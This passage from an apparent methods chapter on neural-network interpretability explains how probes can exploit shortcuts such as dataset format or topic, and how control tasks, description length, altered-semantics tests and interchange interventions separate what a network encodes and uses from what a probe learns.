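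When the same model could reason step by step before answering, it got all four cells right in about three quarters of the sets, so the text contained enough information to solve the task. Sadhu and colleagues ran this version on only 40 of the 200 sets, which leaves an interval of 58.9 to 85.4 per cent. The model could also use far more computation than when it answered at once, so the comparison does not show that the written reasoning itself made the difference.

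Latent Policy Guard is a detector designed to follow whatever policies it receives. Given a list of policies and a scenario that violated one of them, it correctly cited that policy's place in the list 91 to 95 per cent of the time. Removing the violated policy changed 44.5 per cent of its "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Replacing it with one that permitted the conduct changed only 7.1 per cent, about as many as reordering the list (7.5 per cent), so the verdicts barely depended on what the policy allowed.

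A test that changes only the facts can also miss a shortcut. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) trained a system on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, so that the same rule required different actions. The system got both situations right in 98.7 per cent of new pairs, compared with 30 per cent for the baseline. The paper does not call this rule-following, because the system might have learned a general pattern of decisions that works without the stated rule. Excluding that possibility would require keeping the facts the same and changing the rule.

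### Format and topic as shortcuts

Crossed designs are also useful when the property under test usually comes with a particular format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell three types of reasoning apart in the activations of Qwen3-14B. The examples of each type came from a different dataset: logic problems for deduction, school science questions for induction, and short stories with a missing step for abduction (inferring the best explanation). The probes were 100 per cent accurate.

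But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so a probe could get every answer right by recognising the dataset. Probes trained to name the dataset were also 100 per cent accurate. The abduction questions had two answer options while the others had four, but this cannot fully explain the accuracy, because the probes still separated the two four-option datasets almost perfectly.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the format from the activations by regression. They predicted each activation from the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and kept only what this prediction missed. New probes trained on the remainder were about 33.5 per cent accurate, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The researchers concluded that the format explained the entire separation.

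This conclusion is too strong, because the procedure would also have removed a real reasoning signal. Suppose the network had stored the number 1 for every deduction problem, 2 for every induction problem and 3 for every abduction problem. Each number would also be the average for its dataset, so subtracting the value predicted from the dataset's name would leave 0 for every problem.

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) gives the general formula. In simplified form, let *A* be the format, *Y* the property under test and *X* a number in the activation, with

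*X* = *aA* + *bY* + *u* and *Y* = *cA* + *v*,

where *u* and *v* are the parts that the other terms do not explain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*X* = (*a* + *bc*)*A* + *bv* + *u*.

Regression on *A* removes the first term, including *bcA*, which comes from the property itself. This leaves only *bv*, the effect of the part of the property that cannot be predicted from the format. If the format determines the property exactly, as the dataset's name did here, *v* is 0 and nothing remains, however large *b* is.

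The experiment therefore shows only that the original probes may have relied on the format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length. Even this could remove real signal, because different types of reasoning may naturally produce responses of different lengths.

Regression can also remove too little, because a linear regression removes only what is proportional to the format variable. If that variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the activation contains its square, the best-fitting line is flat and the square remains in the activation. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) found this problem in networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. After a linear regression to remove chemical composition, a linear probe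 could no longer predict the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, but a more flexible probe still predicted it with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.68 to 0.95.

Another approach is to train a probe to find the unwanted feature and then delete the direction the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this can damage the information a researcher wants to keep. If the unwanted feature is correlated with the feature under test, the probe may rely partly on both, and deleting its direction removes part of each. Repeating the procedure enough times can destroy all the information in the activation.

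Breaking the correlation in the texts themselves is usually better. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to show whether a language model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and real users' messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova rewrote some users' messages as benchmark questions and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually worded test prompts. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

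| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary use, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training classified prompts almost entirely by format. The probe trained on all four kinds of prompt did not, but it may have learned to recognise the source of a prompt rather than whether it was a test. All the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of conversations, and all the test prompts came from others. The probe scored 100 per cent on the opening lines of dialogues, which need not contain any sign of a test, and this suggests that it recognised the collection. A stricter design would use the same content in all four kinds of prompt.

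This design rules out less than the one for compliance rules. Whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use doesn't depend on its format, so a weighted sum can solve the task by giving the format no weight. Crossing format with label only prevents the format from predicting the label. In the bank example, neither ingredient affects the answer on its own, so a successful system has to combine them.

The topic of a text can mislead a probe in the same way as its format. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on five models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On a broad collection of requests, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996. This fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack.

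The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. Both requests in a pair have the same topic, so comparing their scores largely cancels out the topic's effect. A safety filter has to score each request on its own and use one threshold for all topics. With thresholds set on the broad data, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

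Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs separated the two kinds of request much better than the original probes did in the three models tested. The activations therefore contained a usable difference that the original probes had missed. That difference may not be between harmful and legitimate intent, because the two requests in a pair also use different words.

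## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns

Matched inputs can keep a probe from relying on word counts, topic or format, but the probe may still compute something the network never did. In a cup game, for example, the network might store only a transcript of the swaps, and the probe might learn to compute the ball's position from it. To test for this, researchers also train the probe on a different set of labels and compare its scores on the two sets.

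### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison they invented a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same 45 options and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

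selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

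Selectivity can change which layer seems to encode grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input. The probe's higher accuracy there may therefore come from recognising words, not from the layer encoding grammar better.

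In the cup game, a control task could assign a random cup to each of the nine two-swap games. A probe flexible enough to learn any table of answers would score as follows on average:

| What the activation stores | Real cup | Random cup | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two swaps | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The ball's location | 100% | 63% | 37 |
| The swaps and the location | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 63 per cent arises because three games end at each cup, and a probe that receives only the location must give the same answer for all three. In the last row, the network has computed the location, but selectivity is zero because the network also encodes the transcript. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the probe, rather than the network, computed the location.

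The table also shows that control accuracy depends on the activation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

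A control task also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer. Copying worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and success. The real probes still did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

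### Information and ease of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that there is no real distinction between a network encoding a property and a probe learning it. Let *T* be the property, *S* the sentence and *R* the network's activations for it. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) measures how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. Processing the sentence cannot add information about *T*, so *I*(*T*; *R*) is at most *I*(*T*; *S*). If every sentence produces different activations, the activations determine the sentence, so no information about *T* is lost either and *I*(*T*; *R*) equals *I*(*T*; *S*).

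On this view, the most accurate probe is always the best, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising a probe for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The proof is sound, but it makes probing useless for learning about networks, because the answer is the same for every network that keeps its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information. In six of eleven languages, their probes extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from the language model BERT than from word embeddings, which represent each word without its context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much of this information, so it must have been harder to extract with limited training data.

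Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting a probe's average loss into parts:

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + *D*

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and *D* is how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that a low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well. However, *D* is never negative, so a probe cannot make up for missing information. The formula explains why one probe beats another on the same activations, but it does not distinguish a transcript from a worked-out state, because both can have the same *I*(*T*; *R*).

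*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a better reply by measuring *usable* information, which depends on the kind of probe allowed. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but it is no use to a reader without the key. Similarly, a linear probe can read the ball's location from a record of that location, but cannot work it out from a record of two swaps. Researchers therefore have to specify the kind of probe in their claim, writing "a linear probe can read the ball's location" instead of "the network contains it".

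*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs to predict a property from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she sends to Bob in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. The *description length* is the total number of bits she sends. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe learns it from a few examples and the total is small. A probe that first had to learn the rules of the cup game would usually need more bits.

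This measure can reverse a misleading comparison based on accuracy. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

### Three baselines compared

Voita and Titov's experiments with part-of-speech tags also show how much the choice of baseline matters. Every row below uses ELMo's first layer. The last row uses a different dataset and probe, so its description lengths can't be compared with those in the other rows.

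| Baseline | Accuracy, ELMo | Accuracy, baseline | Kilobits, ELMo | Kilobits, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tag for each word | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Word embeddings | 97.5% | 93.7% | 96 | 173 |
| Network with random weights | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |

Random labels measure how much the probe can memorise. Shuffling labels across individual examples can also reveal scores that are too high for other reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to distinguish five kinds of intervention. Guessing would score 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. Picking the best of many layers and positions could produce such a gap by luck. The real probe's score of 0.506 is still well above 0.29, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with 0.20 would suggest.

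Word embeddings show how much of the answer comes from the word alone. Subtracting their score can be unfair to a later layer, though, because the layer may have added information from the context while losing some about the word. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe the embedding *B* in both conditions:

conditional score = score from *B* and *R* together − score from *B* alone

With ordinary subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. The conditional score showed that the fading information was mainly already in the embeddings, and that information from context lasted much deeper into the network.

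Probing an untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes without learning. Random weights still mix neighbouring words into each activation, and on Voita and Titov's second dataset this cut the description length from 462 kilobits for word embeddings to 294. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network as on ELMo's second layer (96.3 against 96.6 per cent), but much less selective (20.6 against 31.4).

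*Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes *encoding probes*, which predict the activation from the properties rather than the reverse. For the cup game, a researcher could predict the activation from the list of swaps and then check whether adding the ball's location improves the prediction. An improvement would suggest that the activation contains more than the list of swaps.

### A robot whose steps the text leaves out

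None of the three baselines directly tests whether a probe computes its answers from a transcript of the input. An untrained network can preserve a transcript, and random labels follow no rules that a probe could apply to it. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) presents a test for this.

They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The five commands were move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five grids the program produced from them, and then the program itself, which had six to ten commands. The text never showed where the robot was between the start and end of the program.

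After training, the model had to write programs to match new sets of starting and final grids, and it succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations after each command, averaged them over the layers, and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot at that moment: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score (the geometric mean of the three accuracies) was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe, 79.1 per cent for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 per cent for one with two.

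Over the second half of the model's training, these scores closely tracked the rising share of correct programs. But larger probes also did much better than the linear one, as they would if they were running the program themselves from a list of commands.

### Giving the commands new meanings

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations held the robot's real state or only a record of the commands. They kept the programs, starting grids and activations, but changed what the commands meant. They then ran each program again under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands, the new probe could apply the new rules to that record and should do about as well as the original probe. If they held the robot's real state, the new probe would have to convert that state into a different one.

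One set of new meanings, "flip", exchanged left and right. The other, "adversarial", changed every command: "turn right" now meant move, "turn left" meant turn right, "move" meant turn left, and the two marker commands also became turns. Here is what happens to a robot that starts out facing north, with no obstacles nearby:

| Program | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right, move | One square east, facing east | One square west, facing west | One square north, facing west |
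| Turn right, turn left | At the start, facing north | At the start, facing north | One square north, facing east |
| Turn left, turn right | At the start, facing north | At the start, facing north | One square east, facing east |

A probe given only the real state can get every flip answer right by swapping east and west. It cannot get every adversarial answer right, because the last two programs have the same real state but different adversarial states. A probe given the list of commands can get every adversarial answer right.

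All the probes did worse under the new meanings:

| Probe | Real meanings | Drop with flip | Drop with adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 5.9 points | 10.1 points |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 2.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a transcript. The size of the drop matters more than the original 82.3 per cent, because the largest probe still scored 76.1 per cent on adversarial states that the network had no reason to compute. Much of the probe's accuracy therefore did not depend on the network having computed the real states.

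The test also exposed a misleading result from early in training. About a fifth of the way through, the model answered every task with the same program, which repeated the command to pick up a marker nine times. Probes scored well at this stage because there was so little to learn, but they scored equally well on the flip states, so their high scores were not evidence that the network encoded the state.

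A drop in the probe's accuracy is evidence about the network only if the new states are no harder to compute than the real ones. The marker commands don't affect the robot's position or direction under the real meanings, but they turn it under the adversarial ones, so a probe working from a transcript would have more commands to track and might do worse for that reason alone. Flip avoids this problem, but in both tests the model's input already included the final grids, which came from the real meanings and could help a probe predict the real states.

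### One causal model for the data, the network and the probe

Jin and Rinard raised both objections themselves in a second paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), which sets out conditions under which the inference is valid. It treats the whole experiment as one causal system, in which the meanings of the commands affect the probe's score in three ways:

- through the texts that train the network
- through the labels that train the probe
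- through the labels that score the probe.

Only the effect through the network's training texts shows what the network learned. To isolate it, a researcher could train a second network in a world where the commands mean something else, then probe both networks for the real states. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the score when the network trains in world *A* and the probe trains and is tested in world *B*. If *M* is the real world and *M*′ the altered one, then

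network's contribution = acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*).

Training a second large network takes a lot of compute, so the method retrains only the probe to measure acc(*M*, *M*′). Suppose the original network scores 80 per cent on real states and 70 per cent on altered ones. If a network trained in the altered world would score no more than 70 per cent on real states, the original network contributes at least 10 points. The drop is a lower bound on this contribution whenever acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*). The paper also requires acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*), which rules out an altered world that is harder overall. If both conditions hold, a positive drop guarantees a positive contribution whichever world is treated as the real one.

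Symmetry can justify these conditions without a second network. If two commands exchange meanings, texts from the altered world are texts from the real world with the two names swapped, so neither world is harder. Jin and Rinard's main experiment instead rotated the meanings of three commands. Renaming does not fully establish the first condition in that case, because undoing the rotation means rotating the other way. But when they exchanged only "move" and "turn left", the results were nearly identical.

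They also removed the clue in the final grids by showing the starting grid twice, and used random programs instead of the model's own. The scores fell, but the drops, which measure the network's contribution, remained. On states after six to ten commands, which the network had seen as final grids during training, the probe with two hidden layers scored about 51 per cent, and the drop was about 15 points. On shorter and longer programs the probe was more accurate, at about 58 per cent, but the drop was only about 7 points.

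When left and right swapped meanings, the drop was about zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the similarity between the reflected and real states, and they stress that a zero drop is not evidence against a network state. The result still makes the small flip drops in the first study harder to interpret, since some of that difference may have come from the visible final grids.

The method needs an altered world in which the texts would be different. Such a world is easy to construct for a robot, but it is hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

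### When the probe takes the shortcut

A probe can also go wrong by solving an easier problem than the researcher intended. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed models that process both images and text, using diagrams of five labelled shapes (nodes) connected by arrows. One probe had to identify the colour of node A from the model's activation for a small patch of the image. On some patches it was 100 per cent accurate, but it had only learned to identify the colour in the patch, regardless of which node was there.

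The researchers added an equal number of diagrams with no node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable". A probe could then no longer succeed by reading colour alone, and they report that this solved the problem. But a probe might still combine the colour of the patch it reads with a general signal that node A is somewhere in the diagram. To rule that out, "not applicable" would also have to be the right answer for patches showing other nodes when A is present. This objection applies less to the results for the question's text, because words have no colour of their own. Accuracy there rose sharply at the word that named the node.

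In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a probe's training data can push it towards a shortcut. They assigned each of the ten digits its own texture and varied how often handwritten digits appeared in the matching texture. They then trained linear probes to identify the digit from ten fixed representations, including those from pretrained networks, untrained networks and raw pixels. In the conflict test, every image showed a digit in a texture assigned to a different digit.

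| Texture matches digit in probe training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy in conflict test | Names the texture's digit in conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The probe that scored best on familiar data was almost always wrong in the conflict test. Its accuracy was 0.005, far below the 0.1 expected from guessing, because following the texture guarantees a wrong answer. Lowering the quality of the training images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the digit (0.038 in the conflict test). The pattern was similar for photographs of ten kinds of object, where accuracy in the conflict test fell from 0.569 to 0.114.

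Park and colleagues caution that these results show how easily a biased probe can exploit a representation, not how the networks learned to process images. The representations stayed fixed while the probes' training images changed. Probes trained on images with unreliable textures could recover the digit's shape from these same representations more than half the time, so the score of 0.005 does not mean that the shape was missing.

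## Swapping internal states between matched inputs

A network might compute a state without using it to produce its answer. To test for this, researchers change the state inside the network and check whether the output changes as it should.

An early version of this test, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how much its word predictions changed. It found that a probe can easily read a property that the model doesn't use. But erasing a signal reveals little about what it means. If a network gets worse at the cup game, the erased signal could have encoded the ball's location, the last swap or anything else the network needed. Replacing the signal with one from another game is more informative, because the replacement should lead to a particular new answer.

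### One intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention makes this replacement. It starts from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For games with two swaps, a researcher might suppose that the network works out where the ball is after the first swap (its "halfway place") and then applies the second. The researcher also needs a candidate component, such as some of the numbers in a middle layer's activation at the last token.

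Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe the general procedure. For the cups, it would go like this:

1. Choose a base game and a source game. The base game swaps cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, so the ball moves from cup 1 to cup 2 to cup 3. The source game swaps cups 2 and 3, then cups 1 and 3, so the ball stays under cup 1 and then moves to cup 3.
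2. Run the network on the source game and record the component.
3. Run the network on the base game, but replace the component with the recorded values before the later layers use it.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. The halfway place becomes cup 1, and the base game's second swap, of cups 2 and 3, leaves the ball there. The algorithm therefore predicts cup 1.
5. Compare the network's answer with this prediction.

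Both games end with the ball under cup 3, so if the network answers "cup 1", it cannot have copied that answer from either game.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of games. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both.

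### What each pair can show

The score depends heavily on which pairs the researcher chooses. The table shows what the network would answer after the intervention if the component held the halfway place, the last swap or only the final answer. The base game is the same in every row, so if the later layers did not use the component, the answer would stay at cup 3.

| Source game | Source answer | Component holds halfway place | Component holds last swap | Component holds final answer |
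|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 3, then 2 and 3 | Cup 2 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 2 |
| Swap 1 and 3 twice | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 2 | Cup 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 | Cup 3 | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 |

When the source game has the same last swap as the base game but a different answer, copying the halfway place has the same effect as copying the final answer. A component that held only the answer would therefore score 100 per cent on such pairs, but 0 per cent on pairs with the same answer and different halfway places. If the researcher drew both games at random, it would score one third, and so would a component that the later layers ignored.

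Of the sources in the table, only the same-answer source gives a different result for each kind of component. It cannot distinguish a component that holds the answer from one the network ignores, but the hypothesis about the halfway place would be wrong in both cases. Another solution is to have the network keep processing after the intervention, as Zhang and Li did when they copied a recurrent network's memory and then let it process 50 more moves.

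These pairs cannot show whether a component stores the ball's halfway location or the first swap, because the ball always starts under cup 1 and so each determines the other. Longer games do not fully solve the problem, because a component might store a list of the swaps so far. Copying the whole list would have the same effect as copying the ball's location, since later layers could compute the location from it.

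Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Interventions on one component agreed perfectly with an algorithm that stored whether the first word entails the second. But the researchers could split the component into separate representations of the two words, so it did not encode the relation itself. They also tested a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. This time, they could not split the network's record of whether the first two objects were the same into records of the individual objects.

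### Finding the component

A network need not store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose that *p* is the halfway place and *c* is the number of the last swap, using the earlier numbering (0 for cups 1 and 2, 1 for cups 1 and 3, and 2 for cups 2 and 3). The ball ends under cup *c* − *p*, after adding or subtracting 3 where necessary. Now suppose that two neurons store a mixture of these variables:

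- first neuron = 0.8*p* + 0.6*c*
- second neuron = −0.6*p* + 0.8*c*

Later layers undo the mixing and round to the nearest whole numbers. In the base game *p* and *c* are both 2, and in the same-answer source game they are both 1. The algorithm predicts cup 1 after the intervention, but copying single neurons does not produce this answer:

| Copied from the source | Two neurons after copying | *p* and *c* after unmixing | Answer |
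|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8, 0.4 | 2, 2 | Cup 3 |
| First neuron | 1.4, 0.4 | 0.88, 1.16 | Cup 3 |
| Second neuron | 2.8, 0.2 | 2.12, 1.84 | Cup 3 |
| Only *p*, after unmixing | 2.0, 1.0 | 1, 2 | Cup 1 |

A researcher who tried only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network did not use the halfway place. The unmixing step is a rotation of the space of possible activations. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for a suitable rotation automatically. If *R* is the rotation, the method

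1. applies *R* to the activations from the base and source runs
2. replaces chosen coordinates of the rotated base activation with those from the source
3. applies the inverse of *R* and lets the network continue
4. adjusts *R* by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction.

The network does not change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the remaining coordinates can include activity with no effect on the output. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the search found a rotation with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

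The search makes the choice of pairs even more important. If copying the final answer would match the algorithm's predictions on all the training pairs, the search may find a direction that carries only the answer, and held-out pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

### Controls for the answer and the computation

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters carry the operation that a question asks for, such as addition. One head in Qwen looked like a good candidate for questions about adding and subtracting clock times. It led a set of five heads whose removal damaged answers to these questions much more than answers to other kinds of question. Probes could read task information from the selected heads. After Quirke removed the head's activations, restoring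 them in the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But when the source question used the same operation as the target, the log-probability rose by 1.338. The intervention was therefore not specific to addition, so the first increase does not show that the head carried addition into the subtraction question.

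Three controls in the study rule out different explanations:

- A *same-computation* source asks for the target's operation in a different form. If it has as much effect as a source with another operation, the head may be carrying general context.
- A *same-answer* source has the same answer but requires a different operation. If it has a similar effect, the head may be carrying the answer.
- A *random* change of matched size shows how much the output moves when the intervention carries no relevant information.

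Quirke also required the intervention to change which answer the model ranked first, because a small rise in probability does not show that the model performed a different operation. In eight representative cases, restoring a head or set of heads within the same prompt repaired at least 70 per cent of the damage, but none clearly transferred an operation to another prompt.

These failures do not show that the heads never carry an operation, because the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the positive controls worked only under some conditions. Adding a known task signal to Qwen raised its success on an underspecified prompt from 26.7 to 80 per cent, but the same signal never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an intervention overrode the requested operation 94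 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for the strongest control. That result came from one of three training runs, and the other two did not produce a strong signal to test.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* why it helps to compare activations from several sources. They gave Qwen physics problems containing an irrelevant quantity that could lower its confidence in the right answer. Removing four attention heads at one layer more than reversed this drop, scoring 1.870 on a scale where 1 means that the drop disappeared. Swapping in activations from another problem with the same answer scored 0.405, while swapping in activations from an unrelated problem scored −0.037.

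Most of the 0.405 score may not have been specific to the answer, since removing the same heads at another layer gave 0.374. Activations from problems whose irrelevant quantity did not disturb the model scored higher, at 0.590. Mishra and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the full effect was specific to the model's sensitivity.

### Whether the next step uses the edited state

A better sign that a network uses a state is that later steps build on the edited version. If an edit changes the ball's position in the state from cup 2 to cup 1, swapping cups 2 and 3 should leave the ball under cup 1, while swapping cups 1 and 3 should move it to cup 3. An edit that only pushes the network towards answering "cup 1" would get just the first swap right.

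Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran a test of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They trained the model to follow moves through two eight-state systems and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. In Zhang and Li's terms, the visible part identifies the class and the hidden bit identifies one of its two members.

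In the main test, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the current one. At the token for the current hidden bit, they shifted the model's activation from the average for that bit towards the average for the opposite one. After rotating the activation, they changed at most 16 of its 3,584 dimensions and left the text unchanged. The activation therefore indicated a different current state from the one in the text.

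Let *s* be the original state, *s̃* the edited state and *m* the next move. Write *h*(*ms*) for the hidden bit after applying *m* to *s*, and *ĥ* for the bit that the model predicts next. The researchers used cases where the two states lead to different next bits and defined two measures:

- register agreement: *R* = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*ms̃*))
- counterfactual update selectivity: CUS = P(*ĥ* = *h*(*ms̃*)) − P(*ĥ* = *h*(*ms*))

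Register agreement (*R*) is how often the model continues from the edited state. Counterfactual update selectivity (CUS) is *R* minus how often the model continues from the original state. If the model always outputs one of the two bits, CUS equals 2*R* − 1, so an agreement of 0.80 gives a selectivity of 0.60.

Register agreement was 0.80 in one system and 0.91 in the other. Editing the same number of dimensions in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, gave agreement of about 0.02, so the model almost always continued from the original state. In Mistral, a model from another family, agreement was 0.93 and 0.94.

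Shih and colleagues used two further controls to check that the edit supplied a state rather than an answer:

- They kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model gave the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative, by 57 and 68 percentage points in the two systems.
- They copied an activation from another sequence, where the following move had led to a different next bit. In the first system, the model followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases and the copied sequence's continuation in only 20 per cent. The gap was larger in the second system.

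The effect also lasted beyond one step. When the model generated its own sequence of states in the second system, each of the next three states followed the edited version about 86 per cent of the time. The effect was weaker in the first system, but still above chance. These results are strong evidence that the model uses its record of the state, but the researchers had trained it to write that record, and a model without such training may not keep one.

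An intervention can also change answers without writing directly to this record. Shih and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector, the average output of selected attention heads on examples of the task. In the first system, this produced the intended next state in 64.3 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 80 per cent for the edit to the record. At most 13.4 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the state, though later layers might still have used the vector to change the record.

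The researchers found a similar mismatch when they steered Llama to translate from English to Spanish. The effective steering vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for prompts with correct and shuffled examples. When they shortened it to that typical length, it had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at the same layer with the one from the correct prompt did not help either. So the steering that corrected answers about paired lists in Ravulapalli and colleagues' study does not alone show that the models normally use the same directions.

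### Readable in one place, used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer trained to count one to ten objects. The network divides each image into patches and processes them alongside a summary token, which collects information for the final answer. They used pairs of images that contained different numbers of objects.

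In the middle layers, probes could recover the count only poorly from patches containing objects, yet copying one of these patches could change the network's answer. Copying an object's activation from an image with two objects into an image with only that object changed the answer from "one" to "two", and the reverse intervention changed it from "two" to "one". In the final layers, probes could read the count from object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches no longer affected the answer.

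Probes on the summary token reached about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. This may be because attention was still adding information to the token, which could overwrite a copy made in an earlier layer.

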